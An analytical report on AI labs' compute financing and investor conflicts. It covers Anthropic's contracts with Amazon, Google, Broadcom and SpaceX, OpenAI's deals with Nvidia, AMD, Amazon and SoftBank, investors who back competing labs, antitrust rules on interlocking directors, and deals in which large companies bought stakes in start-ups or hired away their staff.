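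Google bought about $10 billion of shares under a March 2026 agreement. Zinner reports that Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion more until December 2030 if it satisfies conditions in certain contracts with other compute companies and meets targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer the money tied to revenue if Anthropic misses the targets. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it has exceeded them so far. The $30 billion that Rijo reported as tied to revenue targets may include the $10 billion of shares Google bought.

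These conditions could make the money hardest to get when Anthropic most needs it. If Anthropic's revenue fell short, Google could withhold its cash, but Anthropic would still owe Google minimum payments averaging about $16.5 billion a year. Anthropic can end its contracts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, though Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

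### Broadcom's rent notes

Broadcom helps Google design its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Anthropic has agreed to lease TPU capacity for five years for $125.2 billion before interest. Broadcom could finance about a third of that by lending Anthropic up to $42 billion through notes, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

Anthropic never receives this money, because the notes only replace rent payments. Rijo found that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% on notes that Anthropic issues during a "Breach Period" under the contract. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent with notes and left the debt unpaid for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%.

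Those are expensive terms for a company that held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments in September. Anthropic said it didn't expect to issue any notes before its share sale, which suggests it regards them as a reserve. They would be an unreliable one, because certain defaults could, according to KSL, make much of the remaining rent due immediately and also limit Anthropic's ability to use the notes to pay it.

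Broadcom doesn't have to provide all the money for the chips it sells. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a company that the four firms are creating to borrow money, buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom gets the revenue when it sells the chips, and in return it has promised to support their resale value up to the amount of the loans with first claim on them. If Anthropic stopped paying and nobody wanted used chips, Broadcom might have to cover much of the lenders' loss. Cape Fear Advisors found a similar company that bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion.

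An outsider looking at Broadcom's sales would therefore see a customer that had paid in full, although Broadcom still carried much of the risk that Anthropic would fail.

### OpenAI's deals, announced and paid

OpenAI's best-known deal of this kind never took effect. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in steps, as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Nvidia warned shareholders in November that a final agreement might never follow, and in March 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the $100 billion investment probably wouldn't happen. By then Nvidia had agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's February funding round.

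In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy six gigawatts of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips. AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or about a tenth of the company. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it takes delivery of chips and AMD's share price reaches set levels, the highest being $600. At that price, 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

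The warrants work like a discount for OpenAI at the expense of AMD's other shareholders, whose share of the company shrinks with each new share issued. They also make OpenAI a part-owner of its supplier, so it would gain when other labs, even its competitors, bought AMD's chips.

Amazon's deal with OpenAI is closer to the ones it made with Anthropic. Amazon promised to invest $50 billion, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion cloud contract. If Amazon invests the full amount, it will equal about 36% of the $138 billion in purchases.

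SoftBank has less to sell OpenAI than the other investors do. It owns the chip designer Arm and is a partner in the Stargate data centres, but it mostly provides cash, so it is more like a financial investor than they are. In December 2025 it finished paying for an earlier $30 billion investment, and it later agreed to invest another $30 billion.

| Partner | Announced | Signed | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
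| Nvidia, original plan | Up to $100 billion | Letter of intent | None |
| Nvidia, February 2026 | $30 billion | Share purchase | Part of the February round |
| AMD | Chips for six gigawatts, up to 160 million shares | Purchase agreement and warrants | Shares, in stages, as chips arrive |
| Amazon | $50 billion | Share purchase and larger cloud contract | $15 billion up front, the rest conditional |
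| SoftBank, February 2026 | $30 billion | Share purchase | Three $10 billion instalments scheduled for 2026 |

### How much of the demand comes from the suppliers' own money

If suppliers' investments paid for most of what labs bought from them, those sales would be poor evidence that anyone else wanted AI. As a rough check, the table compares what each supplier has invested in Anthropic or promised it with the minimum Anthropic must pay that supplier under their contracts. Microsoft's figure comes from *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon's figure includes the $8 billion it invested before 2026 and its $5 billion option.

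| Supplier | Invested or promised | Minimum payments | Financing as a share of payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $33 billion | $110.0 billion | 30% |
| Google, 2026 agreement | $30 billion | $121.3 billion | 25% |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | $44.9 billion | 11% |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion | $125.2 billion | 34% |

At least about two-thirds of the money therefore has to come from elsewhere. The percentage for Amazon is probably too high, because Anthropic will have spent some of Amazon's earlier investment under older contracts.

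Anthropic's customers currently pay it enough to cover its computing costs. Sean reported that its compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against revenue of $17.0 billion. Ojha makes a similar point in *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun* in response to the charge of circularity, arguing that Anthropic has to limit use of its programming tool because real customers want more than it can supply, and that no cloud company could create that demand through accounting.

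Some of those customers are also suppliers. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distributors and competitors. Most of the 44% of revenue that Anthropic gets through their marketplaces presumably comes from the many other businesses that buy Claude there, and so reflects outside demand. But the three companies also use Claude in their own work and products, and the revenue from that use can be circular too.

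Ojha's argument also concerns current demand, while some of Anthropic's commitments run for decades. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If they did, Anthropic would depend much more on its suppliers' money. OpenAI is already in a weaker position than Anthropic because it expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and so needs investors' money to pay some of its bills.

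The suppliers also depend on the labs. Earlier in 2026, The Decoder cited a report that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the $2 trillion that customers had contracted to pay Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. If one of these labs failed, a cloud company that had invested in it would lose money on its stake as well as sales to the lab.

Amazon has more at risk in its Anthropic stake than in its sales to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued its whole position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion in September. At a 30% margin, the $110 billion of purchases Anthropic has promised would earn Amazon $33 billion over ten years. A 14% fall in the value of its position would lose it that much. The valuation is uncertain, since Anthropic valued the notes Amazon holds $15.7 billion lower on the same date, but no reasonable correction would make the sales the larger risk.

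This gives Amazon a strong interest in keeping Anthropic in business. Amazon has much less reason to offer Anthropic low prices, because it keeps most of each extra dollar it charges, as the hold-up calculation showed.

### Who gets scarce chips

A supplier that owns part of a lab may let that lab buy chips ahead of others. Suppose two labs each offer $1 billion for the same capacity, and the supplier owns 14% of one of them. If getting the capacity would raise that lab's value by $2 billion, the supplier would gain $280 million on its shares by choosing it. The other lab would need to offer almost $1.3 billion to compete. A lab that no large supplier owns shares in is therefore at a disadvantage in a shortage, even if it can pay the normal price.

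By the same reasoning, a supplier has reason to favor its own models over those of a lab it partly owns, because it keeps all the value its own models create. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The warning isn't evidence that any supplier has done so.

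There is good evidence that owning a competing model doesn't stop a company from selling compute. Anthropic has committed to buy TPU capacity from Google and other suppliers for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, in addition to its existing contract with Google. Google has evidently decided that these sales and its Anthropic shares are worth more than keeping the chips from a competitor, at least in the amounts it has agreed to sell. The public doesn't know how much more Anthropic asked for.

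Anthropic could also lose supply for reasons other than favouritism. In early November 2026 it had about $895 billion of commitments, of which about $213.8 billion was under contracts that could be ended or that depended on conditions, such as a data centre company finding finance. For example, $34.9 billion of its agreement with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, ends if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on a building. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculated that Anthropic expected to pay almost all of the $213.8 billion after September 2027.

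In these cases Anthropic doesn't have to pay, but it also doesn't get the chips, and replacing them quickly is expensive. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, at prices it described as significantly higher than those in its long-term contracts. Its compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and it named short-term compute as one of the main reasons for its operating loss that quarter.

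### Do several suppliers reduce dependence?

Defenders of these arrangements usually argue that the suppliers compete with each other. Anthropic runs its models mainly on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's graphics chips, and has recently added AMD's chips. Forlini reported that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to different chips across different clouds, and that the company credits this software with keeping costs down and making it less dependent on any one supplier.

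Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 supports part of that claim. When it ran short of capacity, it rented hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips from a company it hadn't used before. A lab whose software worked only on Trainium would have had to wait for Amazon. Anthropic has also signed contracts with several smaller cloud companies, including one with Akamai worth $11.6 billion.

But even if Anthropic moves work away from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, it still owes them minimum payments. These average about $34 billion a year, by Sean's arithmetic. Anthropic was spending about $39 billion a year on compute at its third-quarter rate, so leaving one of these suppliers would save it very little. Its real choice is where to buy the extra compute it needs as it grows. That could still be a lot of business, and suppliers have a reason to compete for it.

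The three chip families are also less independent than they appear. Two are controlled by Amazon and Google, which both sell competing AI models. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures chips for all three, so a problem at its factories could affect every supplier at once. Anthropic may also depend more on a single supplier for training than for its other work. In a 2026 funding announcement on GIC's website, it described Amazon as its "primary cloud provider and training partner".

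Anthropic plans to reduce this dependence through Anthropic Direct, under which it leases chips and places them in data centres that other companies build and run for it. This should give the cloud companies less power over the prices it pays and the capacity it gets. But the largest lease is for TPUs, so Anthropic still relies on Google's design and on Broadcom. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that Broadcom's roles as both supplier and lender create potential conflicts of interest that might affect Anthropic's access to compute.

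### Renting from SpaceX

Anthropic rented the Nvidia chips from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI and its Grok models. Musk had once called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

SpaceX had spare chips at Colossus 1, the data centre it rented to Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, summarised a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at the newer Colossus II, according to its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026). This fits the expectation that a supplier gives its own models priority, although Anthropic later got some capacity at Colossus II too.

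Under the terms SpaceX published in the spring, Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. The payments would total nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). After the first three months, either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice.

The companies had greatly enlarged the deal by October. Anthropic may now spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, probably in December 2026. Neither company can cancel the two main agreements before January and March 2027 respectively. After that, either can leave on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that the agreements could end by early April and the end of May 2027.

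The $120.5 billion is therefore a maximum. Six months at the full rate, from December to May, would cost Anthropic $18.6 billion, about 15% of the advertised total, and it would pay less if it ended the first agreement in April. Amazon's contract has a smaller stated value but is much harder to leave.

Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short notice period: "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". In a letter to the US securities regulator, SpaceX said it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. SpaceX was explaining why it didn't need to publish the contracts, so it had a reason to make the deal sound replaceable. The deal has since become much harder to replace. One customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, about $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic.

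If Bloomberg is right, SpaceX received roughly half of what Anthropic spent on compute that quarter. Because Anthropic could use several kinds of chip, it had grown faster than its regular suppliers could support, but much of that growth now depended on a competitor. SpaceX isn't among Anthropic's main shareholders, so it has less reason than Amazon or Google to care about Anthropic's long-term value. Its main interest is the rent, which would be about $37 billion a year at the full rate. SpaceX can spend that money on Grok.

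That income gives SpaceX a strong reason not to cancel. The reason would be weaker if another customer offered more for the chips, or if SpaceX needed them for a model it expected to earn more. Both are most likely during a shortage, when Anthropic would struggle to find a replacement in 90 days. Anthropic isn't due to pay for most of the $213.8 billion of less certain capacity until after September 2027, so it could have to wait months for that capacity.

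Anthropic is more likely to leave when compute is plentiful, which is also when SpaceX would have the most trouble finding another tenant. Anthropic has said it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that capacity becomes available. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up the SpaceX agreements first.

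## Investors who back several competing labs

Dozens of funds that sell neither chips nor cloud services also have divided interests, because they own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Economists call holding shares in competing companies "common ownership." Until recently, the best-known venture firms tried to avoid it, at least when two companies were competing for the same customers.

### The old norm and how it gave way

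A venture firm traditionally bought a large stake in a young company, put a partner on its board and advised it. Accel Partners owned 11.4% of Facebook when Facebook went public, and Benchmark owned 11% of Uber, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*. Each firm had a partner on the company's board. Someone who regularly hears a company's plans can't comfortably advise its main competitor too, so firms usually backed only one of several competing companies.

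The norm was looser in practice. Most start-ups share a venture investor with at least one other company in their industry, as Uber and Lyft did, according to Ofer Eldar and Jillian Grennan's *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth* (2023). Venture capitalists said that start-ups rarely insisted on exclusivity, in a news report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Asks Investors Not To Back Rival Startups* (2024). But two companies in the same industry may hardly compete, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to many of the same customers. Three venture capital experts called the overlap between the two labs' investors unusual or even unprecedented in WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides*.

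OpenAI first faced this problem on its own board. Reid Hoffman, an early investor and a director, co-founded a competing lab, Inflection, in 2022. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to colleagues that he felt betrayed, according to messages published in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Altman was more forgiving, because Hoffman had supported OpenAI when nobody else would and helped it get its first deal with Microsoft. Altman added that OpenAI now had enough leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors, which he thought only a few companies could ever do.

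In about 2023, investors were still asking permission to back a competing lab. Sound Ventures, the firm of the talent manager Guy Oseary, already owned part of OpenAI when it wanted to invest in Anthropic, and it got the consent of both Altman and Amodei. In 2024 Sequoia Capital, which had owned OpenAI shares since 2021, joined a $6 billion funding round for xAI. The Information compared backing several labs to buying an index fund. In February 2026 Sequoia and Altimeter Capital, another OpenAI investor, were preparing to invest in Anthropic, and Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) called the practice "once taboo".

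As Siegler argued, the labs' need for money explains much of the change. By September 2026, Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion from private investors and OpenAI more than $180 billion. Facebook, by comparison, raised $2.4 billion before it went public. Because the labs need fifty times as much, no single venture firm could buy a tenth of one.

Steve Kaplan, an economist who has studied venture contracts, told WIRED that some firms were afraid of missing the next big thing. More than 20 firms turned Anthropic down in its early days, according to Anjney Midha, who did invest, and few funds want to tell their clients that they missed both OpenAI and Anthropic. WIRED suggested that OpenAI's former limit on investors' returns may also have pushed some funds towards Anthropic.

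### How many investors the labs share

In June 2026, WIRED used PitchBook, a database of private investments, to count the investors that OpenAI and Anthropic shared. It found about 90, which made up about 42% of OpenAI's investors and roughly a third of Anthropic's. About 30 were hedge funds, private equity firms or wealth managers, which commonly invest in competing companies. The other 60 or so were venture firms and individual investors of the kind that used to back only one of several competitors.

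A New York Times article published in The Philadelphia Inquirer that September, also citing PitchBook, reported that at least 95 investors had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. That is 41% of OpenAI's roughly 230 investors and 32% of Anthropic's roughly 300, almost the same proportions as in June. The extra five could be new investors or a difference in how the reporters counted.

Both counts probably miss some investors, because private deals are hard to track. WIRED noticed that PitchBook's list of OpenAI's investors left out even Amazon. But the counts also include investors with little connection to either lab, such as those who bought second-hand shares from employees. Madrona Ventures came to own part of both labs by accident, when OpenAI bought one of its start-ups and Anthropic bought another.

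A count of shared investors also gives a fund with a few million dollars of second-hand shares the same weight as Sequoia. The fraction of each lab that these investors own would be more useful, but PitchBook's list contains only names.

Funding announcements are better evidence of deliberate choices. At least a dozen direct investors in OpenAI, including Founders Fund, Iconiq and Insight Partners, joined Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, according to poweredbyai.app's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead* (2026). Anthropic named 31 investors when it announced its next round in May, and WIRED found that at least 13 of them also owned part of OpenAI.

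A few large firms still back only one of the two labs. Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures chose OpenAI, while Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst chose Anthropic. Menlo partner Matt Murphy told WIRED that the firm never considered OpenAI because it doesn't back direct competitors. Menlo and Thrive had also each set up a fund in 2024 to put more money into their chosen lab, so they had more to lose than most investors if the other lab won.

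### OpenAI's request to its investors

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation. It asked investors in the round not to fund five companies it regarded as close competitors, according to sources cited in Reuters' *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (2024). The five were the labs Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, and Perplexity and Glean, which make AI search tools.

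OpenAI seems to have wanted the soft promise that Altman had described two years earlier. A person with direct knowledge of the request told The Information that investors had no contractual duty to comply and would face no punishment if they didn't. One investor that had put a large sum into the round said OpenAI's objection alone wouldn't stop it from backing a competitor.

Musk and xAI called the request an illegal boycott and asked a federal court to forbid it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes the declaration Altman gave in response. He said that, as far as he knew, nobody at OpenAI had told investors they could invest only if they stayed out of competitors. He said OpenAI had told "certain investors", who would receive its confidential information on an ongoing basis, that it would end their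 access if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors. He understood this to be standard in the industry.

The press reports and Altman's declaration could both be accurate. OpenAI may have asked every investor for loyalty while planning to enforce only the narrower rule about information. The scope of that rule depends on the meaning of "non-passive", which Altman didn't define in the passage the judge quoted. The term presumably covers taking a board seat at Anthropic but not buying a tiny stake with no special rights.

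The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused the injunction in March 2025. xAI relied mainly on three newspaper articles, which she treated as hearsay, and couldn't produce a statement from any investor. Its finance chief said one OpenAI investor had told him it was avoiding xAI because of the request, but xAI submitted his account too late. xAI had also raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors, so the request can't have cut off its funding. The judge took no position on whether OpenAI's reasons were genuine. In May 2026, a jury sided with OpenAI on a different claim, about OpenAI's nonprofit mission (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*).

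OpenAI did not publicly punish the investors who ignored its request not to back competitors. Altman denied that they would be shut out of future funding rounds, according to Deep News' *Capital Shows No Allegiance*. Some may have lost access to confidential information, which neither they nor OpenAI had much reason to announce. By early 2026, so many had ignored the request that OpenAI would have lost a large part of its investor base if it had punished them all.

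### How a shared investor could harm a lab

Altman's declaration was about leaks. Private companies often give their main investors information that public companies keep to themselves, and an investor in two labs could pass one lab's information to the other, even without handing over a document. For example, an investor who knew that one lab would cut its prices next month and urged the other lab's managers to review their own prices would give away most of the secret, perhaps without meaning to.

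A shared investor may also do less to help a lab. Venture firms help start-ups recruit staff, find customers and raise more money. Under the earlier payoff formula, a fund with equal stakes in two labs gains nothing when one takes a customer from the other, so it has little reason to help win that customer. This would matter most in a crisis, when an investor in both labs could let the weaker one fail and expect the survivor to pick up some of its customers. An investor with everything in the failing lab would have to consider rescuing it.

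Investors try to prevent leaks with information barriers, rules that keep the people handling one investment from learning secrets about another. A firm can assign separate teams, restrict files, or have a partner leave the room when a competitor comes up. OpenAI's rule was a simpler barrier because it kept the information from reaching the investor at all. Barriers are more believable at a large asset manager than at a venture firm where a few partners decide on every investment together. Even a perfect barrier doesn't change the investor's incentives, since everyone at the firm knows it has stakes in both labs.

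Executives can also use conflict rules to try to remove directors who supervise them closely. In April 2023 Altman suggested that Adam D'Angelo leave OpenAI's board over a conflict of interest. D'Angelo ran Quora, whose chatbot service used models from OpenAI and its competitors. Helen Toner, another director at the time, testified that the board had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training its own competing frontier models would disqualify a director, and Quora wasn't training any. In testimony that Heath published, she said Altman and Brockman seemed to be looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively. Toner helped fire Altman that November, so she isn't a neutral witness, but a vague conflict rule would give any chief executive such an excuse.

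### What US law forbids

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, forbids one person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time, but the ban doesn't cover shareholders who own stock in both. Holding both positions is itself the violation, so nobody has to prove that the director passed on a secret. The ban applies only to corporations above certain size thresholds, which the Federal Trade Commission adjusts every year. For 2026 they are about $54.4 million in capital, surplus and undivided profits, and $5.4 million in competing sales. OpenAI and Anthropic are far above both.

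Adebayo Ogunlesi's position is an example of what the ban appears to leave out. He is a senior managing director at BlackRock, an asset manager, and runs its infrastructure investment business. He was also on OpenAI's board in February 2026, when BlackRock funds invested in Anthropic. Deep News called this the most striking conflict of interest in the round. But section 8 doesn't appear to apply, because BlackRock doesn't sell AI models, and owning Anthropic shares doesn't make it or Ogunlesi an Anthropic director.

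The risk is that Ogunlesi learns OpenAI's plans and BlackRock's fund managers use them to trade Anthropic's shares or advise Anthropic. His work is in infrastructure, so BlackRock should be able to keep him apart from the people who choose technology shares. He also owes OpenAI legal duties as a director. When OpenAI's board appointed him, it presumably knew that BlackRock's funds invest in many companies.

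The position would be harder to defend if someone from BlackRock also joined Anthropic's board, even if that person wasn't Ogunlesi. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department argued in the Musk case that section 8 bars such links "regardless of form", according to *Director Interlocks* (2025), and they wanted the ban to cover board observers too. The Justice Department had recently enforced the ban. Cadwalader's *Board Observers Are Subject to the Antitrust Laws’ Prohibition on Interlocking Directorates* mentions two people it required to leave Epic Games' board because they also served on Tencent's.

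In the Musk case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California did not decide whether the agencies were right about observers. xAI had complained about Hoffman, a director of both Microsoft and OpenAI until March 2023, and Deannah Templeton, the Microsoft employee who was an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. Both overlaps had ended before xAI made the claim, so the court held that xAI had no current injury. A competitor that wants to challenge a shared director in court therefore has to act while the person still holds both positions, or show that the overlap is about to resume.

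### Evidence from other start-ups

The most direct evidence that shared investors change what start-ups do comes from drug development. In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, Taylor, Li and Liu (2023) studied more than 1,000 early-stage drug projects at nearly 500 start-ups, whose backers included 764 venture firms. The field suits such research because outsiders can see which companies are working on similar treatments and when each project reaches a new stage of testing.

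Researchers studied what drug start-ups did after a competitor made progress on a closely related drug. If the two companies shared a venture investor, the lagging start-up was less likely to advance its own project or get more venture money. Knowledge at Wharton explains that investors could still get value from such companies by steering them towards projects that didn't overlap.

This might be good or bad for patients. If two companies are paying to develop nearly the same drug, stopping one project frees money for something else but leaves the other with less competition. Taylor and colleagues found that the effect was stronger where research was expensive, which suggests investors wanted to avoid paying twice. It was also stronger where the technologies were similar and there was little other competition, which suggests investors also wanted market power. Overall, the researchers judged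 that shared ownership probably benefited society.

In an early draft, Li, Liu and Taylor reported that 39% of the start-ups they studied shared a venture firm with a close competitor. They also found that this harmed competition only in certain cases, such as when the market had few competitors or the venture firm held a larger stake.

Eldar and Grennan reached a more favourable result by studying changes in the law. A director who learns of a business opportunity through one company can be liable for taking it to another. At different times, some American states began to let companies waive that liability, so Eldar and Grennan could compare start-ups affected by the change with those that weren't. After the change, venture firms invested in more companies within the same industry, and more of those companies shared directors. They report that start-ups in these portfolios raised more capital,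 failed less often and had more successful sales or stock market listings.

Shared directors seem to have been the main reason, because they carried useful information between companies. That makes the result less reassuring for AI labs. Two software start-ups with different customers can both gain from hearing what worked at the other, but if Anthropic learned how OpenAI had made its models cheaper to run, Anthropic would gain and OpenAI would lose its advantage. An industry average can't show how often this happens between the two fiercest competitors.

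The economist Mario Leccese studied technology start-ups that shared an investor with a competitor, separating those the investor backed first from those it added later. The later ones raised more capital and were more likely to get follow-on funding than start-ups without a shared investor. The first ones benefited only if the investor backed the competitor in the same year. Otherwise they were at a disadvantage, especially as competition within the portfolio grew. Sequoia backed OpenAI first and Anthropic later, so if the pattern applies to labs, OpenAI had good reason to object. OpenAI's fundraising hasn't obviously suffered, though it might have raised money on better terms if its investors hadn't had Anthropic as an alternative.

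### Do small stakes make the conflict harmless?

Investors who back both labs usually answer that they own too little of either to matter. PitchBook's Kyle Stanford told WIRED that individual investors now hold such small shares that they see less internal information and have less power over the company's direction. Even some of Anthropic's well-known backers, such as Menlo, Lightspeed and Iconiq, own as little as 1%, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026).

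The drug study supports this defence, because the harm to competition appeared where the venture firm had a larger stake. A fund with 1% of Anthropic and no board seat can't make it cancel a model. But access to a lab's information doesn't depend on the size of a stake in the same way. Altman's declaration confirms that OpenAI gave some investors continuing access to its secrets, even though all but its largest few outside shareholders owned small stakes. At Anthropic's share-sale price, 1% was also worth about $11 billion, enough to make a fund care which lab wins.

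One investor told WIRED that its stake in one of the labs was too small to conflict with its larger stake in the other. That may reassure the lab in which it owns more, but not the lab in which it owns less, because the investor has more to gain from the first lab's success. Amazon is a safer ally for Anthropic than for OpenAI for the same reason.

Another defence is that both labs can succeed. A venture capitalist compared them to Pepsi and Coke, and a large investor expected both bets to pay off because demand for AI is so widespread. If so, one lab's growth does the other little harm. Tom Nicholas, a historian of venture capital at Harvard, inferred from the overlap that either few investors expect one lab to take the whole market, or they can't tell which lab would. If the second explanation is right, the labs' interests do conflict, and backing both only protects the investor from picking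 the wrong one.

Common ownership could in theory make competition between labs less intense. An investor with large stakes in two labs would dislike paying twice for similar training runs, just as the drug investors disliked paying for similar trials. It might want the labs to spend less on beating each other, which could leave more time for safety testing. But the drug investors held back the company that was behind and let the leader continue. A shared owner who did the same in AI would leave fewer labs near the frontier without necessarily slowing the leader, and customers might pay higher prices.

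So far the shared investors have instead kept funding competing labs. In February 2026 they put money into Anthropic's $30 billion round while OpenAI was completing a round more than three times as large. Withholding funds from one lab would have meant giving up an investment that most of them were afraid to miss, and with so many other investors waiting to buy, the lab would probably have raised the money without them.

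## Competitors that buy stakes or hire away a lab's staff

An investor that develops its own AI models can use a lab's secrets itself, whereas a venture fund that backs two labs can only pass them from one to the other. Such an investor may also want a start-up's people more than its shares. Meta's investment in the data company Scale AI in June 2025 is the clearest test of how labs react when a competitor buys into a company they rely on.

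### Meta and Scale AI

Scale was a supplier to AI labs, not a frontier lab. It organised people to label data and rank chatbots' answers, and labs used the results to train their models. Its customers included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. A company that does this work can learn what its customers are trying to teach their next models.

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing the company at a little over $29 billion. The shares were non-voting, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, left to run Meta's new "superintelligence" team but stayed on Scale's board, Nguyen (2025) reported in *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*. Scale planned to distribute some of the money to its shareholders, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*.

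Google gave up work with Scale worth about $200 million a year because it didn't want to share strategic information with a company tied to Meta, R&D World reported. Microsoft and xAI were also reportedly pulling back. OpenAI's motives are less clear. Its finance chief first said it would keep using Scale (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*). Days later, a spokesperson said OpenAI was phasing out the work, but had started doing so before Meta's deal because it needed more specialised data (Fortune, 2025). Google's departure is therefore better evidence that Meta's stake drove customers away.

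Data Phoenix noted that Scale insisted it was still independent and would protect its customers' data. Google was understandably not satisfied. Meta's lack of voting rights limited what it could order Scale to do, but a Scale director was now running AI research at Meta, which competed with Scale's customers.

Meta could also afford for Scale to lose those customers. Even if Scale had kept half of Google's $200 million as profit, Meta's share of the loss would have been only $49 million a year. If Meta mainly wanted Wang and his colleagues, the damage to Scale's other business was a small extra cost.

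Scale has since moved away from serving labs. In July 2026 it named Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, as CEO. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Scale's business of building AI applications for other companies was due to overtake its data business within 18 months. *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (Sina Finance, 2026), a brief report from December, lists EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US defence department as clients. Scale's last confirmed valuation is from Meta's deal.

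That same week, Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that helps labs refine their models. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still described OpenAI and Google as customers of that team, so they may not have left completely. Scale said it was continuing to invest in the business. Some of the decline might have happened without Meta, since OpenAI was probably not the only lab that needed more specialised data.

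A competitor's stake doesn't always drive customers away. Anthropic has kept growing quickly with Google as a large shareholder. But Google's stake is much smaller than Meta's stake in Scale, and Anthropic's chief executive hasn't gone to work for Google. Scale's customers could also replace it more easily than a lab can replace a cloud company.

### Licensing the technology and hiring the team

In 2024, three large companies got most of what they wanted from AI start-ups without buying them, by paying to license the technology and hiring the founders and many of the staff. Lawyers call this a "reverse acquihire", a term that Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) explains.

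Microsoft was the first competitor to buy a stake in a lab and then hire away its staff. In June 2023 it helped lead a $1.3 billion funding round for Inflection, a lab co-founded by Mustafa Suleyman and Reid Hoffman. Nine months later it hired Suleyman and most of the staff. Microsoft paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. Inflection used the money to repay its investors.

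Amazon followed in June 2024 by hiring the founders and about 66% of the employees of Adept, which was building AI agents and was valued at over $1 billion. Adept's former chief executive took over one of Amazon's AI units. In August, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI, which runs a popular chatbot app. Character.AI's chief executive, Noam Shazeer, who had earlier quit Google in frustration, returned there as one of three people leading work on the Gemini models.

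| Start-up | Large company | Date | Reported payment | Who left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection | Microsoft | March 2024 | $650 million | Suleyman and most of the staff |
| Adept | Amazon | June 2024 | A licence fee | The founders and about 66% of staff |
| Character.AI | Google | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Shazeer and other researchers |

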